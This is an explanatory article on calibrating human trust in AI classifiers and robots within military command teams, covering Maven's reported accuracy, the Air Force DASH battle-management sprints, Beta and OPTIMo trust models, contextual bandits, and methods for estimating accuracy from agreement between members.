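# Trust calibration for robots and AI classifiers in human-AI command teams

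## Human-AI command teams and what calibrated trust means

A human-AI command team is a group of people and machines that watches a situation and decides what to do about it. Robots, drones and satellites gather images, AI software sorts them, human analysts check some of what the software produces, and a commander acts on the result. Armed forces build such teams largely because their sensors outrun their staff. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

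Nobody on a human-AI command team can check everything the others do, so each member has to decide how far to trust the others, usually before anyone knows who was right. Trust calibration is the match between how far a member trusts another and how reliable that other member is on the task at hand.

### A robot, a classifier, an analyst and a command centre

A human-AI command team might have four members. A ground robot drives along a road and photographs a shape under a tarpaulin. A classifier, an AI system that assigns an input to one of several categories, labels the image "rocket launcher" with a confidence of 0.91. A human analyst looks at the image and the label, then passes the label on or rejects it. A command centre then sends a patrol, orders a strike or does nothing. Wan and colleagues' *DASH* (2025) simulated a similar surveillance team, with one human analyst, a command centre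 and one AI agent that received input from several ground robots.

Errors can enter at any stage. There may be mud on the lens, the classifier's training data may not have included this kind of launcher, the analyst may be tired, or the command centre may be using an old map. Ground truth, the correct answer, may arrive a week later or never. If the command centre does nothing, nobody lifts the tarpaulin to check whether the classifier was right.

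### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the research starts from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An analyst needs to trust the classifier only when they can't easily lift the tarpaulin to check and have something to lose if the classifier is wrong.

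Reliance means acting on an agent's output, with or without trust. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) summarises Lee and See's framework, in which trust combines with self-confidence and other attitudes to form an intention, and workload and task demands then help determine what the person does. An analyst with 400 images to check in one hour may therefore accept a classifier's labels without trusting them. Another may trust the classifier completely and still redo its work because the rules require it. Many studies nonetheless treat reliance as trust, which the National Academies committee counts among the things holding the field back.

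Over-trust means trusting an agent more than its reliability warrants, and under-trust means trusting it less. An observer cannot identify either from behaviour alone. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help with the flight because he was convinced it would endanger him. His decision was a case of under-trust only if the assistant was safe.

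Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. Experimenters study it by giving people wrong suggestions. Over-trust can cause it, but so can haste. In the running example, the analyst sees wheels that no launcher has but still approves the "launcher" label.

Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee good results. The National Academies committee cites conflicting experiments and one explanation from the literature it reviews, that calibration stops mattering when the person and the machine do well and badly on the same cases. An analyst who knows which camouflaged vehicles the classifier gets wrong gains nothing from that knowledge if the analyst gets the same ones wrong. The committee also notes that it can make sense to rely on a machine that does a job worse than a person would, if this frees the person for something more important. A commander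 may reasonably accept a mediocre vehicle count so that the analyst can study the tarpaulin.

### How researchers measure trust, reliance and trust scores

Trust is an attitude, so researchers mostly measure it by asking operators to rate how far they trust the system on a numbered scale, ideally before and after they work with it. A single rating covers a whole session, so researchers cannot tell from it whether the analyst doubted the system on the images it misclassified.

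Researchers can measure reliance by counting how often an analyst passes the classifier's label. A better method is to have the analyst answer first, then show the label and count how often the analyst switches to match it. Even then, a total can mislead. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and two analysts each pass 80 labels. The first passes 78 correct labels and 2 wrong ones. The second passes 64 correct and 16 wrong, which is what picking 80 labels at random would produce on average. Both analysts' reliance matches the classifier's 80% reliability, but only the first is useful as a check on it. The difference shows up in the pass rates for correct labels (97.5% against 80%) and wrong labels (10% against 80%).

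A trust score is a number that software assigns to a team member, human or machine, to represent its reliability. "Trust" is a loose term here, because the software has no attitude and nothing at stake. In the fullest version of Wan and colleagues' simulation, the AI agent uses trust scores to prioritise tasks. If a member's score is below a set threshold, the system treats the member as possibly compromised by an attacker and issues a bait task to confirm this before triggering any defence. The baseline version has no scores, and the robots, the AI agent and the analyst continue to work independently even when their outputs conflict.

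One can test a trust score the way one tests a weather forecaster, by collecting every occasion when a team member's score was 0.8 and counting how often that member was right. If that rate is far from 80%, the score is miscalibrated. The test requires ground truth, which command teams tend to lack.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Reliability is rarely a single number, although the discussion so far has compared trust with it as if it were. Suppose the robot sends 1,000 images and 20 of them show a launcher. The classifier catches 90% of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other images. That gives 18 correct launcher labels, 2 misses and 49 false alarms. Its accuracy is 94.9%, lower than the 98% a program would get by answering "no launcher" every time. Of the 67 images it labels "launcher", only 18 (27%) show one.

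The general formula is short. If p is the share of images that show a launcher, h the share of launchers the classifier catches, and f the share of other images that set off a false alarm, then

share of launcher labels that are correct = hp / (hp + f(1 − p)).

If the same robot moves to a depot where half the images show launchers, the share of its "launcher" labels that are correct rises from 27% to about 95%, while overall accuracy slips to 92.5%, even though the classifier has not changed. On the first road, a single level of trust in the classifier would be wrong for both labels. The analyst should doubt a "launcher" label but accept a "no launcher" label almost without question, since 931 of 933 such labels are correct.

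False alarms and misses also have different consequences. A false alarm may lead to a strike on a tractor, while a miss may allow a launch. Which is worse depends on how the command centre uses the label, so the classifier's designers cannot decide this alone.

The confidence score attached to a label can be much higher than the classifier's actual accuracy. In 2021 an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental targeting AI that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. Simpson blamed the training data, according to Air Force Times. The National Academies committee uses the term concept drift for the broader problem, in which current situations differ from those in a system's training. An analyst who learned to trust a classifier over a summer of clear days does not yet know how reliable it is in bad weather.

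### Maven's accuracy figures

The best-known real figures come from Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to bring AI to military intelligence and targeting. Its main software platform, the Maven Smart System, uses technology from the data company Palantir. According to CSIS, computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite or drone video with a yellow box, and human analysts review and validate the labels. A user can then compare the aircraft or weapons available for a strike. Maven resembles the running example but operates at a much larger scale. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

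According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times was still citing these figures in March 2026, but they are old and provide little evidence of how the current system performs.

An average can hide large differences in accuracy between conditions. Suppose accuracy in bad conditions was 30%. If a quarter of the test images came from bad conditions, an overall accuracy of 60% implies 70% in good ones. If half did, it implies 90%, which is above the analysts' average. A commander who knew only the 60% figure would under-trust the system on a clear day and badly over-trust it in fog. A single percentage also doesn't separate false alarms from misses. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air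 Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. Counting correct labels on visible tanks would not reveal those misses.

Newer accuracy figures are hard to find. CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since 2023 and 2024, but the measures CSIS gives are of speed and staffing. In exercises in those years, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, puts capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before large language models were added to the system and 5,000 afterwards, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. Manson worries that the ability to cross-check is eroding at that pace.

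Evidence from outside the Pentagon is less favorable. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early military use of AI in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars and found that civilian harm had increased, with no evidence that AI reduced it. The companion article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), also reports no evidence of more accurate targeting. A rise in deaths after a system is introduced does not prove that the system caused it, since the number and kind of strikes may also change. Bad strikes can also result from errors other than mislabeled targets. Early findings on the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, point to outdated intelligence.

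The number of people who must decide how far to trust Maven keeps growing. CSIS estimates that it has about 80,000 users, and Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October 2026. New users may well under-trust the present system if they have heard the "60%" figure, and they have no number to calibrate against if they have heard only that it has "dramatically improved."

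### The Air Force decision sprints

The US Air Force has been unusually open about testing teams of this kind. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) are unrelated to Wan and colleagues' simulation, which has the same acronym. In each sprint, software teams spend about two weeks in Las Vegas with battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The teams write AI tools and test them in a simulated battle. These tools recommend actions, while the classifier in the running example labels images, but the battle manager, like the analyst, has to accept or reject the machine's output.

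The April 2025 sprint had the clearest published design. Battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software, which recommended what could and should be done about a given object on the battlefield. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that decision time fell seven-fold, the software answered more than twice as many problems as the humans alone, and its error rate was on par with theirs. Henley writes for the Air Force's own public affairs office. Because the run without the software came first, some of the gain may be due to practice.

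The task in the Air Force's July 2025 DASH wargame was to pick the best weapon for a target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes 45-minute simulated runs in which the tools produced ranked lists, often with reasons. Reports of the speed-up range from 16-fold to 400-fold, depending on how it is calculated. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave the lower figure. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude said that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) converts those numbers to a 400-fold difference per plan.

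AI tools can generate more recommendations than people have time to check, which makes it harder to judge how far to trust them. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds each, one person would need nearly 17 hours to check 6,000 of them. For one company's tool, a single fix would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. Operators work from the top of a ranked list, so they need to know how often the top entry is wrong, which an average over all recommendations does not measure.

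Claude also said that some of the July plans would not have worked. The War Zone's headline attributed this to "hallucinations", the usual word for things a language model makes up. But in Claude's example, a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, the software had left out a relevant fact rather than invented one. That kind of error is worse for calibration because only people who know the weapon would notice that its seeker cannot see through cloud, whereas any battle manager would spot an airfield that does not exist.

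The third sprint, in September 2025, required complete battle plans and produced the most striking results. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the human plans. The organisers saw no hallucinations. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution. The operators faced problems outside their normal training and worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet in the briefing package beforehand, and none of the six companies' tools was ready for real use.

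The design gives two more reasons for caution. The 97% comes from the best of several tools, while the 48% describes human performance in general. The simulation also could not fully include weather, which had caused problems for the software in July, so staff scripted its effects by hand as airfield closures or delays. A commander who assumed that the 97% applied on a cloudy day would be making the same mistake as with Maven's average.

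In May 2026 the Air Force chained the three functions together, with tools from different companies passing results to one another. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one captain said the team now completed five or six taskings in the time it used to need for one. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports early findings on speed and the number of options, but the analysis was still under way when it appeared. Error rates matter more in a chain because errors at each step add up. If three tools were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the chain would be right only about 73% of the time.

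The published record of the sprints contains little evidence about trust. After the April 2025 sprint there was "anecdotal evidence" of greater confidence. After the September sprint, Henley wrote that trust "steadily increased" and quoted Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a sceptic at first, who came to trust the system more because some of its outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start. That trust may be well calibrated for a tool that produces first drafts, or it may equally be a response to speed and convenience, which Nguyen also praised. It is impossible to tell which without trust ratings from before and after the sprint and a count of how often operators accepted bad plans.

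Air Force assessors judged which plans were valid, and researchers from the service's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on workload and teamwork during the July 2025 sprint. Comparing each operator's acceptances with those validity judgements would have measured calibration directly. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* describes software that tracked each run in real time during another sprint, in which a member of the Space Force led the crew, but it gives no figures for accuracy or trust. Ohlund says the experiments are now moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those problems are closer to real command work, but they will make it harder to judge whether an operator was right to accept the machine's plan.

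## How trust follows an agent's successes and failures

Trust is easiest to study when one person watches one agent and always learns the correct answer. In the running example, someone would have to lift the tarpaulin after every label and immediately tell the analyst whether the classifier was right. Command teams rarely get such feedback, but most of what researchers know about how trust changes comes from experiments that provide it.

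### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent a person's trust in an agent with two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, follows a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities that cannot leave that range. Its mean is

mean trust = α / (α + β).

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. Both start above zero because people arrive with expectations, and larger starting values represent firmer expectations.

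Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, adapted the rule to sessions of several tasks and added a term for what teammates report. For direct experience alone, the update after a session is

new α = α + s × success rate

new β = β + f × failure rate,

where s and f are the weights that this particular person gives to success and failure.

Suppose an analyst starts with α = 8 and β = 2, so mean trust is 0.80, and has weights s = 1 and f = 3. The classifier then gets 7 of 10 labels right. The new α is 8 + 0.7 = 8.7, the new β is 2 + 3 × 0.3 = 2.9, and mean trust falls to 8.7 / 11.6 = 0.75. An analyst who starts with α = 80 and β = 20 also has a mean of 0.80, but the same session lowers it only to 0.79.

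If the agent's reliability r stays constant, mean trust eventually settles at

rs / (rs + (1 − r)f).

With equal weights, trust settles at r. When failures weigh three times as much as successes (s = 1, f = 3), trust in a classifier that is right 70% of the time settles at 0.44. If trust means the expected chance of a correct label, an analyst with these weights will never become calibrated, however long they watch. That assumption is doubtful, because someone who rates their trust at 0.44 may not mean 44%.

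Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people, who each steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones' threat detector was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model predicted each person's ratings from typical values for the other 38 people, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.101 for an older time-series model. The error rose to 0.085 when the model received a new rating only every 25 trials, so its accuracy depends partly on how often people are asked for ratings.

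The model counts each task as a success or a failure, which poorly describes a battle plan that is mostly right. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) presents a later variant that uses a continuous measure of performance instead and updates trust at every step of a task.

### OPTIMo: inferring trust from behaviour

An analyst may stop trusting a classifier for reasons unrelated to its record of successes and failures. A trust model that uses only this record cannot detect that loss of trust. The Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo) also uses the person's actions. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, developed it with data from 21 people who supervised a simulated drone as it followed coastlines, roads and forest paths. They could take over the controls when the drone strayed.

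OPTIMo assigns a probability to every possible level of trust and revises these probabilities every few seconds, based on how well the robot is doing and whether its performance has just changed. It then adjusts them to fit the supervisor's behaviour. If the supervisor has taken the controls, high trust becomes less likely, unless there was another reason to step in, such as a new route. Supervisors could also press a button to report that they had gained or lost trust, and they gave a full rating after each session.

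Interventions were strongly associated with trust ratings, while the robot's own count of its failures was only weakly associated with them (p = 0.08). Xu fitted OPTIMo to each person's first five sessions and used it to predict their ratings in the next five. The typical error was 0.16 for a version that updated every three seconds and 0.12 for one that updated once a session. The older time-series model, fitted to each person's record of robot failures, had an error of 0.32.

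In Guo and Yang's comparison, OPTIMo had a higher error than the Beta model, 0.139 against 0.072. However, they had removed the behavioural inputs so that all the models worked from the robot's performance alone. The result shows that the Beta model makes better use of a performance record, but not how the two would compare if OPTIMo could also use the interventions, as it was designed to do.

In a command team, an analyst intervenes by overriding a label. But an analyst in a hurry may override almost no labels, and OPTIMo would then tend to overestimate their trust.

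### Do failures weigh more than successes?

In both data sets, failures changed trust more than successes did. Guo and Yang's fitted weights for failure were generally larger than those for success. Xu gives figures for one supervisor, whose expected trust rose by 0.0064 for every three seconds of good work, dropped by 0.0118 when the robot first failed, and kept falling by 0.0089 every three seconds until the robot recovered. Xu saw the same tendency in many other participants but did not publish a count.

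Trust can fall more after a failure than it rises after a success without any bias. Suppose the analyst starts with α = 8 and β = 2, and gives successes and failures equal weight by adding 1 to α for each correct label and 1 to β for each wrong one. One correct label raises mean trust by 0.018, while one wrong label lowers it by 0.073, four times as much. Someone who expects the classifier to be right 80% of the time should learn more from a failure because it is more surprising. Any bias is the part of the difference that surprise doesn't explain. With a failure weight of 3, the drop would be 0.185 instead of 0.073.

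In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. After each of ten trials per task, people saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. The researchers reanalysed the 7,200 trials in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), controlling for how far each outcome was from what the person expected. They found that people were still somewhat less likely to revise their estimate when the AI had been right than when it had been wrong (odds ratio 0.88). This may reflect a bias towards failures, or more simply that someone whose estimate is already near 100% has little room to raise it.

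The asymmetry may also depend on what there is to learn. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge from an AI's confidence score alone whether it was right, over 50 trials with feedback. Their fitted model gave people different learning rates for right and wrong answers, and these rates varied with the way the AI's confidence was misleading. They interpret this as people prioritizing the most informative errors. The evidence that failures change trust more than successes do is good enough to make f > s a sensible default for predicting an analyst's trust, but f should come from that analyst's own ratings where they exist.

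### Early failures

In the Beta model, each new outcome is added to a growing record of past outcomes, so a failure on the first day changes trust more than the same failure a month later. Most of Guo and Yang's participants followed this pattern. Their trust varied at first and then settled. Some of Xu's participants said their trust "fluctuated a lot initially". In Biswas and colleagues' data, about 37% of estimates changed after each of the first three trials, compared with 29% to 33% after later ones.

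In the Beta model, the final totals depend only on how many successes and failures there were, not on their order, so an early failure need not do lasting damage. It matters because of what people do while their trust is low. For example, an analyst who stops consulting the classifier on the second day will not see the successes that would have restored their trust.

Some evidence instead suggests that the latest event has more influence on trust. *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Obi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment with 53 people in which distrust was greater when the robot's last remembered attempt was a failure. A count of successes and failures cannot reproduce this effect.

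### Differences between people

Guo and Yang sorted their 39 participants into three types. Most were "Bayesian decision makers", who behaved roughly as the model predicts. "Oscillators" reported trust that fluctuated throughout. "Disbelievers" reported low trust whatever the drones did, and four people almost always gave very low ratings.

In the reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues, people left their estimate unchanged after feedback on 67.3% of trials. Some never changed it in all 30 trials, even though it was inaccurate. By the end of a task, their estimates were off by 0.295 on average, compared with 0.211 for everyone else. However, some people may have changed their minds without changing their estimates, because they rounded their answers or did not bother to report a small shift.

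A training session of ten trials is too short to find out which type an analyst is. Biswas and colleagues simulated people who followed a known rule for ten trials, then tried to identify the rule from the data. They identified the rule correctly 60% of the time for people who never updated, 40% for people who reacted differently to successes and failures, and 4% to 16% for most of the other rules.

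Li and Steyvers tested a condition in which the AI's confidence was reversed, so that a high score meant it was probably wrong. By the last 20 trials, 44% of people in that condition still could not judge the AI's answers with more than 60% accuracy. Fewer than 15% failed to learn when the AI was only overconfident or underconfident. Analysts can probably get used to an overconfident classifier, but many will not work out that its confidence is reversed.

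### Predicting trust and prescribing it

The Beta model and OPTIMo both try to reproduce the trust a person reports, including trust that is badly mistaken. To find out whether the trust is mistaken, one needs a separate calculation of what the evidence supports. Biswas and colleagues used the standard one:

supported estimate = (S × starting estimate + right answers) / (S + all answers).

S measures how firmly a person held their starting estimate, expressed as the number of earlier answers it would have rested on. It was calculated by asking people in advance how their estimate would change after one right or one wrong answer. The benchmark therefore takes each person's starting point as given and measures only how they learn from there.

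This is the Beta model with equal weights and every answer counted. For the analyst in the worked example, S is 10 and the starting estimate is 0.80. After 7 right answers out of 10, the supported estimate is (8 + 7) / 20 = 0.75, the same as the trust the model predicted with s = 1 and f = 3. The analyst would therefore appear perfectly calibrated if checked only after the first session. After 20 such sessions, however, predicted trust is 0.52 and the supported estimate is 0.70.

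A commander may have good reason to be more alarmed by a failure than reassured by a success. That should affect how certain they must be before acting, but not their estimate of the agent's reliability. A commander can require 95% certainty before a strike without underestimating a classifier's accuracy as 44% when it is 70%.

People in the 2026 experiment moved their estimates in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as the benchmark. In the reanalysis, the estimates that did change moved about 95% as far as the benchmark. This figure overstates how well people learned, because it excludes the times they should have revised their estimates but did not. Still, it suggests that learning was slow on average largely because people often did not revise at all, rather than because everyone revised slightly too little.

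### When reliability changes during a mission

Everything so far assumes that the agent's reliability stays constant, which Guo and Yang list among their model's limitations. The robots in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) also have fixed reliability. In the US Army Research Laboratory position paper *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, Marusich, Files and colleagues point out that most studies of how trust changes have kept reliability constant. They warn of hysteresis, meaning that trust can lag well behind a change in the system.

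Arithmetic alone can produce such a lag, because a long record of past labels makes trust slow to change. Suppose the analyst follows the benchmark exactly, and the classifier gets 180 of its first 200 labels right in clear weather. The totals are then α = 188 and β = 22, and trust is 0.90. If fog then reduces accuracy to 50%, trust takes about 205 more labels to fall to 0.70. It would have taken about 25 if the fog had arrived after only 20 clear-weather labels, 18 of them correct.

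Forgetting rules deal with this by giving old outcomes less weight. In the simplest version, the software multiplies both totals by 0.95 before adding each new result, which gives it a memory of about 20 labels. Trust then falls from 0.90 to 0.70 after about 14 foggy labels. The estimate is also noisier, so if the classifier's accuracy stays at 90%, it will typically vary by about five percentage points either side of that figure, compared with two for the full count of 200. A short memory works well when the weather changes by the hour, but a longer one is better in stable conditions, such as a warehouse.

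Obi and colleagues use a different rule in their simulated search teams. Trust shrinks by a fixed fraction at each step, then rises or falls depending on whether the robot did better or worse than expected. With a decay rate of 10%, trust in an idle robot would fall from 0.80 to below 0.40 in seven steps, although nothing had gone wrong. Shrinking α and β together is the better way to discount old evidence, since it keeps the mean at 0.80 and only makes it more responsive to new evidence.

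It is uncertain whether people forget in any of these ways. Li and Steyvers' model, in which each surprise shifts trust by a fixed fraction and old outcomes therefore fade, matched people's judgements on 75% of trials. But the AI's behaviour never changed partway through their experiment. Biswas and colleagues changed the AI's accuracy by moving people from one task to another, and found that people carried their expectations over. A person who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with one 3 to 4 points higher, even though the tasks had little in common. An analyst who moves from counting trucks to spotting launchers will probably also carry over some trust from the first task.

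### Contextual bandits

An analyst who can see fog in an image could lower their trust in the classifier before it fails, by keeping separate records of its successes and failures on clear and foggy images. This works only if the analyst has already seen how the classifier performs in fog. A person can manage two records, but real images also vary in angle, range, season and terrain, so software has to keep the records.

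Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose software that rates individual opinions, not the team member overall. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options, receives a reward for each choice, and learns which option earns the highest reward in which circumstances. Here the options are the possible answers, and the circumstances include the features of the case and the opinions of the human and the AI. The algorithm estimates the best answer, and the software marks each opinion as one to trust if it matches that answer and as one not to trust if it doesn't. Henrique and Santos measure miscalibration as the reward the team lost by following the wrong opinions.

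The researchers replayed data from three earlier studies, on speed dating, defendants released before trial, and colonoscopies, and report rewards 10% to 38% higher. In the colonoscopy data, endoscopists who had seen an AI's advice were right about 85% of the time, and the AI alone about 87%. The best bandit algorithm, a small neural network, reached about 96%. A bandit built on decision trees reached 75%, worse than the doctors without any advice, but it was the best of the three bandits on the defendant data. A command team would have to find out which algorithm suits its own task before relying on one.

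The 96% may also be too high. The data contained 8,619 diagnoses of 504 lesions, about 17 per lesion, and Henrique and Santos shuffled them. By the time the algorithm reached a diagnosis, it had usually already received the result for the same lesion from another doctor's diagnosis. Its inputs included the AI's confidence, which could help it recognize the lesion.

Shuffling also removed any drift over time, so the replay did not test how the method handles changing reliability. In principle, a bandit should cope well with changes that show up in its inputs, such as fog, but badly with changes that do not, such as a new kind of camouflage. The linear version that Henrique and Santos used weights old and new results equally, so it would need a forgetting rule to discount older results.

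No live team has used the method yet. It also depends on rewards that arrive immediately and accurately, which Henrique and Santos acknowledge is often unrealistic. The Beta model and the benchmark need the same kind of feedback. A trust score based on consensus among team members does not need it, but uses agreement as a substitute for correctness.

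## What agreement and conflict between a classifier and an analyst prove

Even when nobody checks the true answer, a team can compare the classifier's answer with the analyst's. In a two-way choice, such as "launcher" or "no launcher", a conflict proves that one of them is wrong, but not which one. Agreement doesn't prove that either is right, since both may be wrong. How much a conflict or an agreement should change the team's trust in either depends on how accurate they are and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

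### The chance of being right after agreement and after conflict

Suppose the classifier is right with probability a and the analyst with probability h, whichever answer is correct. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the analyst is no more likely to be wrong about an image when the classifier is wrong about it. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

chance that both are right, given agreement = ah / (ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)).

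When they conflict, exactly one of them is right, and

chance that the classifier is right, given conflict = a(1 − h) / (a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)).

After a conflict, the analyst's chance of being right is one minus the classifier's. With a = 0.60 and h = 0.84, the averages reported for Maven and its analysts in 2024, the two would agree on 57% of images. The classifier would be right about 89% of the time after agreement and 22% after conflict. These figures are only illustrative, because identifying an object is rarely a two-way choice and nobody has published how often Maven and its analysts make the same mistakes.

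A conflict also lowers the analyst's chance of being right, but only from 84% to 78%. In Wan and colleagues' *DASH* simulation, agreement raises the trust scores of everyone in the chain and conflict lowers them. Both changes are in the right direction as long as each member does better than chance, but they should differ in size.

These probabilities apply to a single label, whereas a trust score summarises the classifier's whole record. After each agreement, software can add 0.89 to the Beta model's total of successes and 0.11 to its total of failures. After each conflict, it can add 0.22 and 0.78. If the classifier is right 60% of the time, its score then stays at 0.60 on average. Counting every agreement as a full success and every conflict as a full failure would instead push the score towards the agreement rate. A classifier that was right 95% of the time would then score 0.81, because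 an analyst who is right 84% of the time would often wrongly contradict it.

The formulas average over both answers, and the average can mislead when launchers are rare. On the earlier road, 2% of images show a launcher, and the classifier has a 90% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. Suppose the analyst does better, with a 95% catch rate and a 2% false-alarm rate. When both say "launcher", they are right about 95% of the time, compared with 27% for the classifier alone. But when only the analyst says "launcher", there is a launcher just 9% of the time, so the analyst is usually wrong in that kind of conflict despite being more accurate overall.

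### Why two members' agreement rate reveals neither one's accuracy

All of this requires knowing a and h. It would be convenient to work them out from how often the two members agree, which a team can count without any ground truth. If q is the agreement rate, some algebra gives

2q − 1 = (2a − 1)(2h − 1).

The agreement rate gives one equation with two unknowns, the classifier's accuracy and the analyst's. A rate of 56.8% fits a classifier that is right 60% of the time and an analyst who is right 84% of the time, or the reverse. It also fits two members who are each right about 68% of the time, or a perfect classifier with an analyst who is right 56.8% of the time. Accuracies of 40% and 16% fit too, because two members who are usually wrong will often be wrong together.

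If errors are independent and both members beat chance, each member's accuracy is at least the agreement rate. The conflict rate limits how accurate the members can be even without independence. Every conflict contains one error, so if two members conflict on 43% of images, their error rates add up to at least 43%, and at least one of them is wrong on more than a fifth of the images.

If a team knows one member's accuracy, for example from known-answer checks (tasks whose correct answers someone knows in advance), it can use the equation to estimate the other's. If the analyst is right 84% of the time and agrees with a new classifier on 70.4% of images, the equation gives the classifier an accuracy of 80%.

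Another option is to use two sets of images. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) adapts a method from medical testing in which two classifiers label two data sets. There are six unknowns: how often each classifier catches a positive case, how often each correctly rejects a negative one, and how common positive cases are in each set. Each data set supplies three independent frequencies, so there are as many frequencies as unknowns. A team could use images of a road with few launchers and a depot with many, but the estimates would be wrong if launchers were harder to recognise in one place than the other, for example because those at the depot were better camouflaged.

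### What a third member adds

Suppose a drone pilot also labels each object, from a different angle and without seeing the other labels. The team now has three pairs of members, which give three equations for the three unknown accuracies.

Let the classifier be right 90% of the time, the analyst 80% and the pilot 70%. If their errors are independent, the classifier and analyst will agree on 74% of images, the classifier and pilot on 66%, and the analyst and pilot on 62%. Someone who knows only these three rates can compute 2q − 1 for each pair, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If p1 is the classifier's accuracy, then

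(2p1 − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

so 2p1 − 1 = 0.8 and p1 = 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 for the analyst and 0.7 for the pilot.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the classifier right only 10% of the time. Three members with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often as the real ones. Choosing the positive root therefore requires assuming that each member does better than chance. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell make this assumption in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, which gives the same solution in terms of error rates. If errors are independent and every pair agrees more than half the time, the three members either all beat chance or all fall below it, so it is enough to know that one of them beats chance.

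The method needs many images. With 100, an agreement rate will typically be off by about five percentage points. If the analyst and pilot happened to agree on 57% of images instead of 62%, the calculation would give the classifier an impossible accuracy of 102%. With 10,000 images, the typical error is half a point, and an agreement rate of 61.5% instead of 62% would give the classifier an accuracy of 91%.

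Having more members also helps in estimating accuracy. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) shows how to estimate the accuracies of many classifiers at once from their covariances, which measure how closely each pair's answers vary together.

### Dawid and Skene's method

The general form of this approach long predates modern AI. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating how often each observer makes mistakes in patient records when the true entry is unavailable. The method works with any number of categories and allows an observer's accuracy to vary between them. It gives each observer a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer when a given answer is correct.

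The calculation starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It uses the guess to fill in every member's confusion matrix, then uses the matrices to compute a new probability for each possible true label. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) describes the same procedure for classifiers.

The resulting labels can differ from a majority vote. Suppose the analyst and pilot label an object "launcher" and the classifier labels it "no launcher", on a site where half the objects are launchers. If their accuracies are 80%, 70% and 90% respectively, the chance of a launcher is 51%, so the classifier's label almost cancels out the other two.

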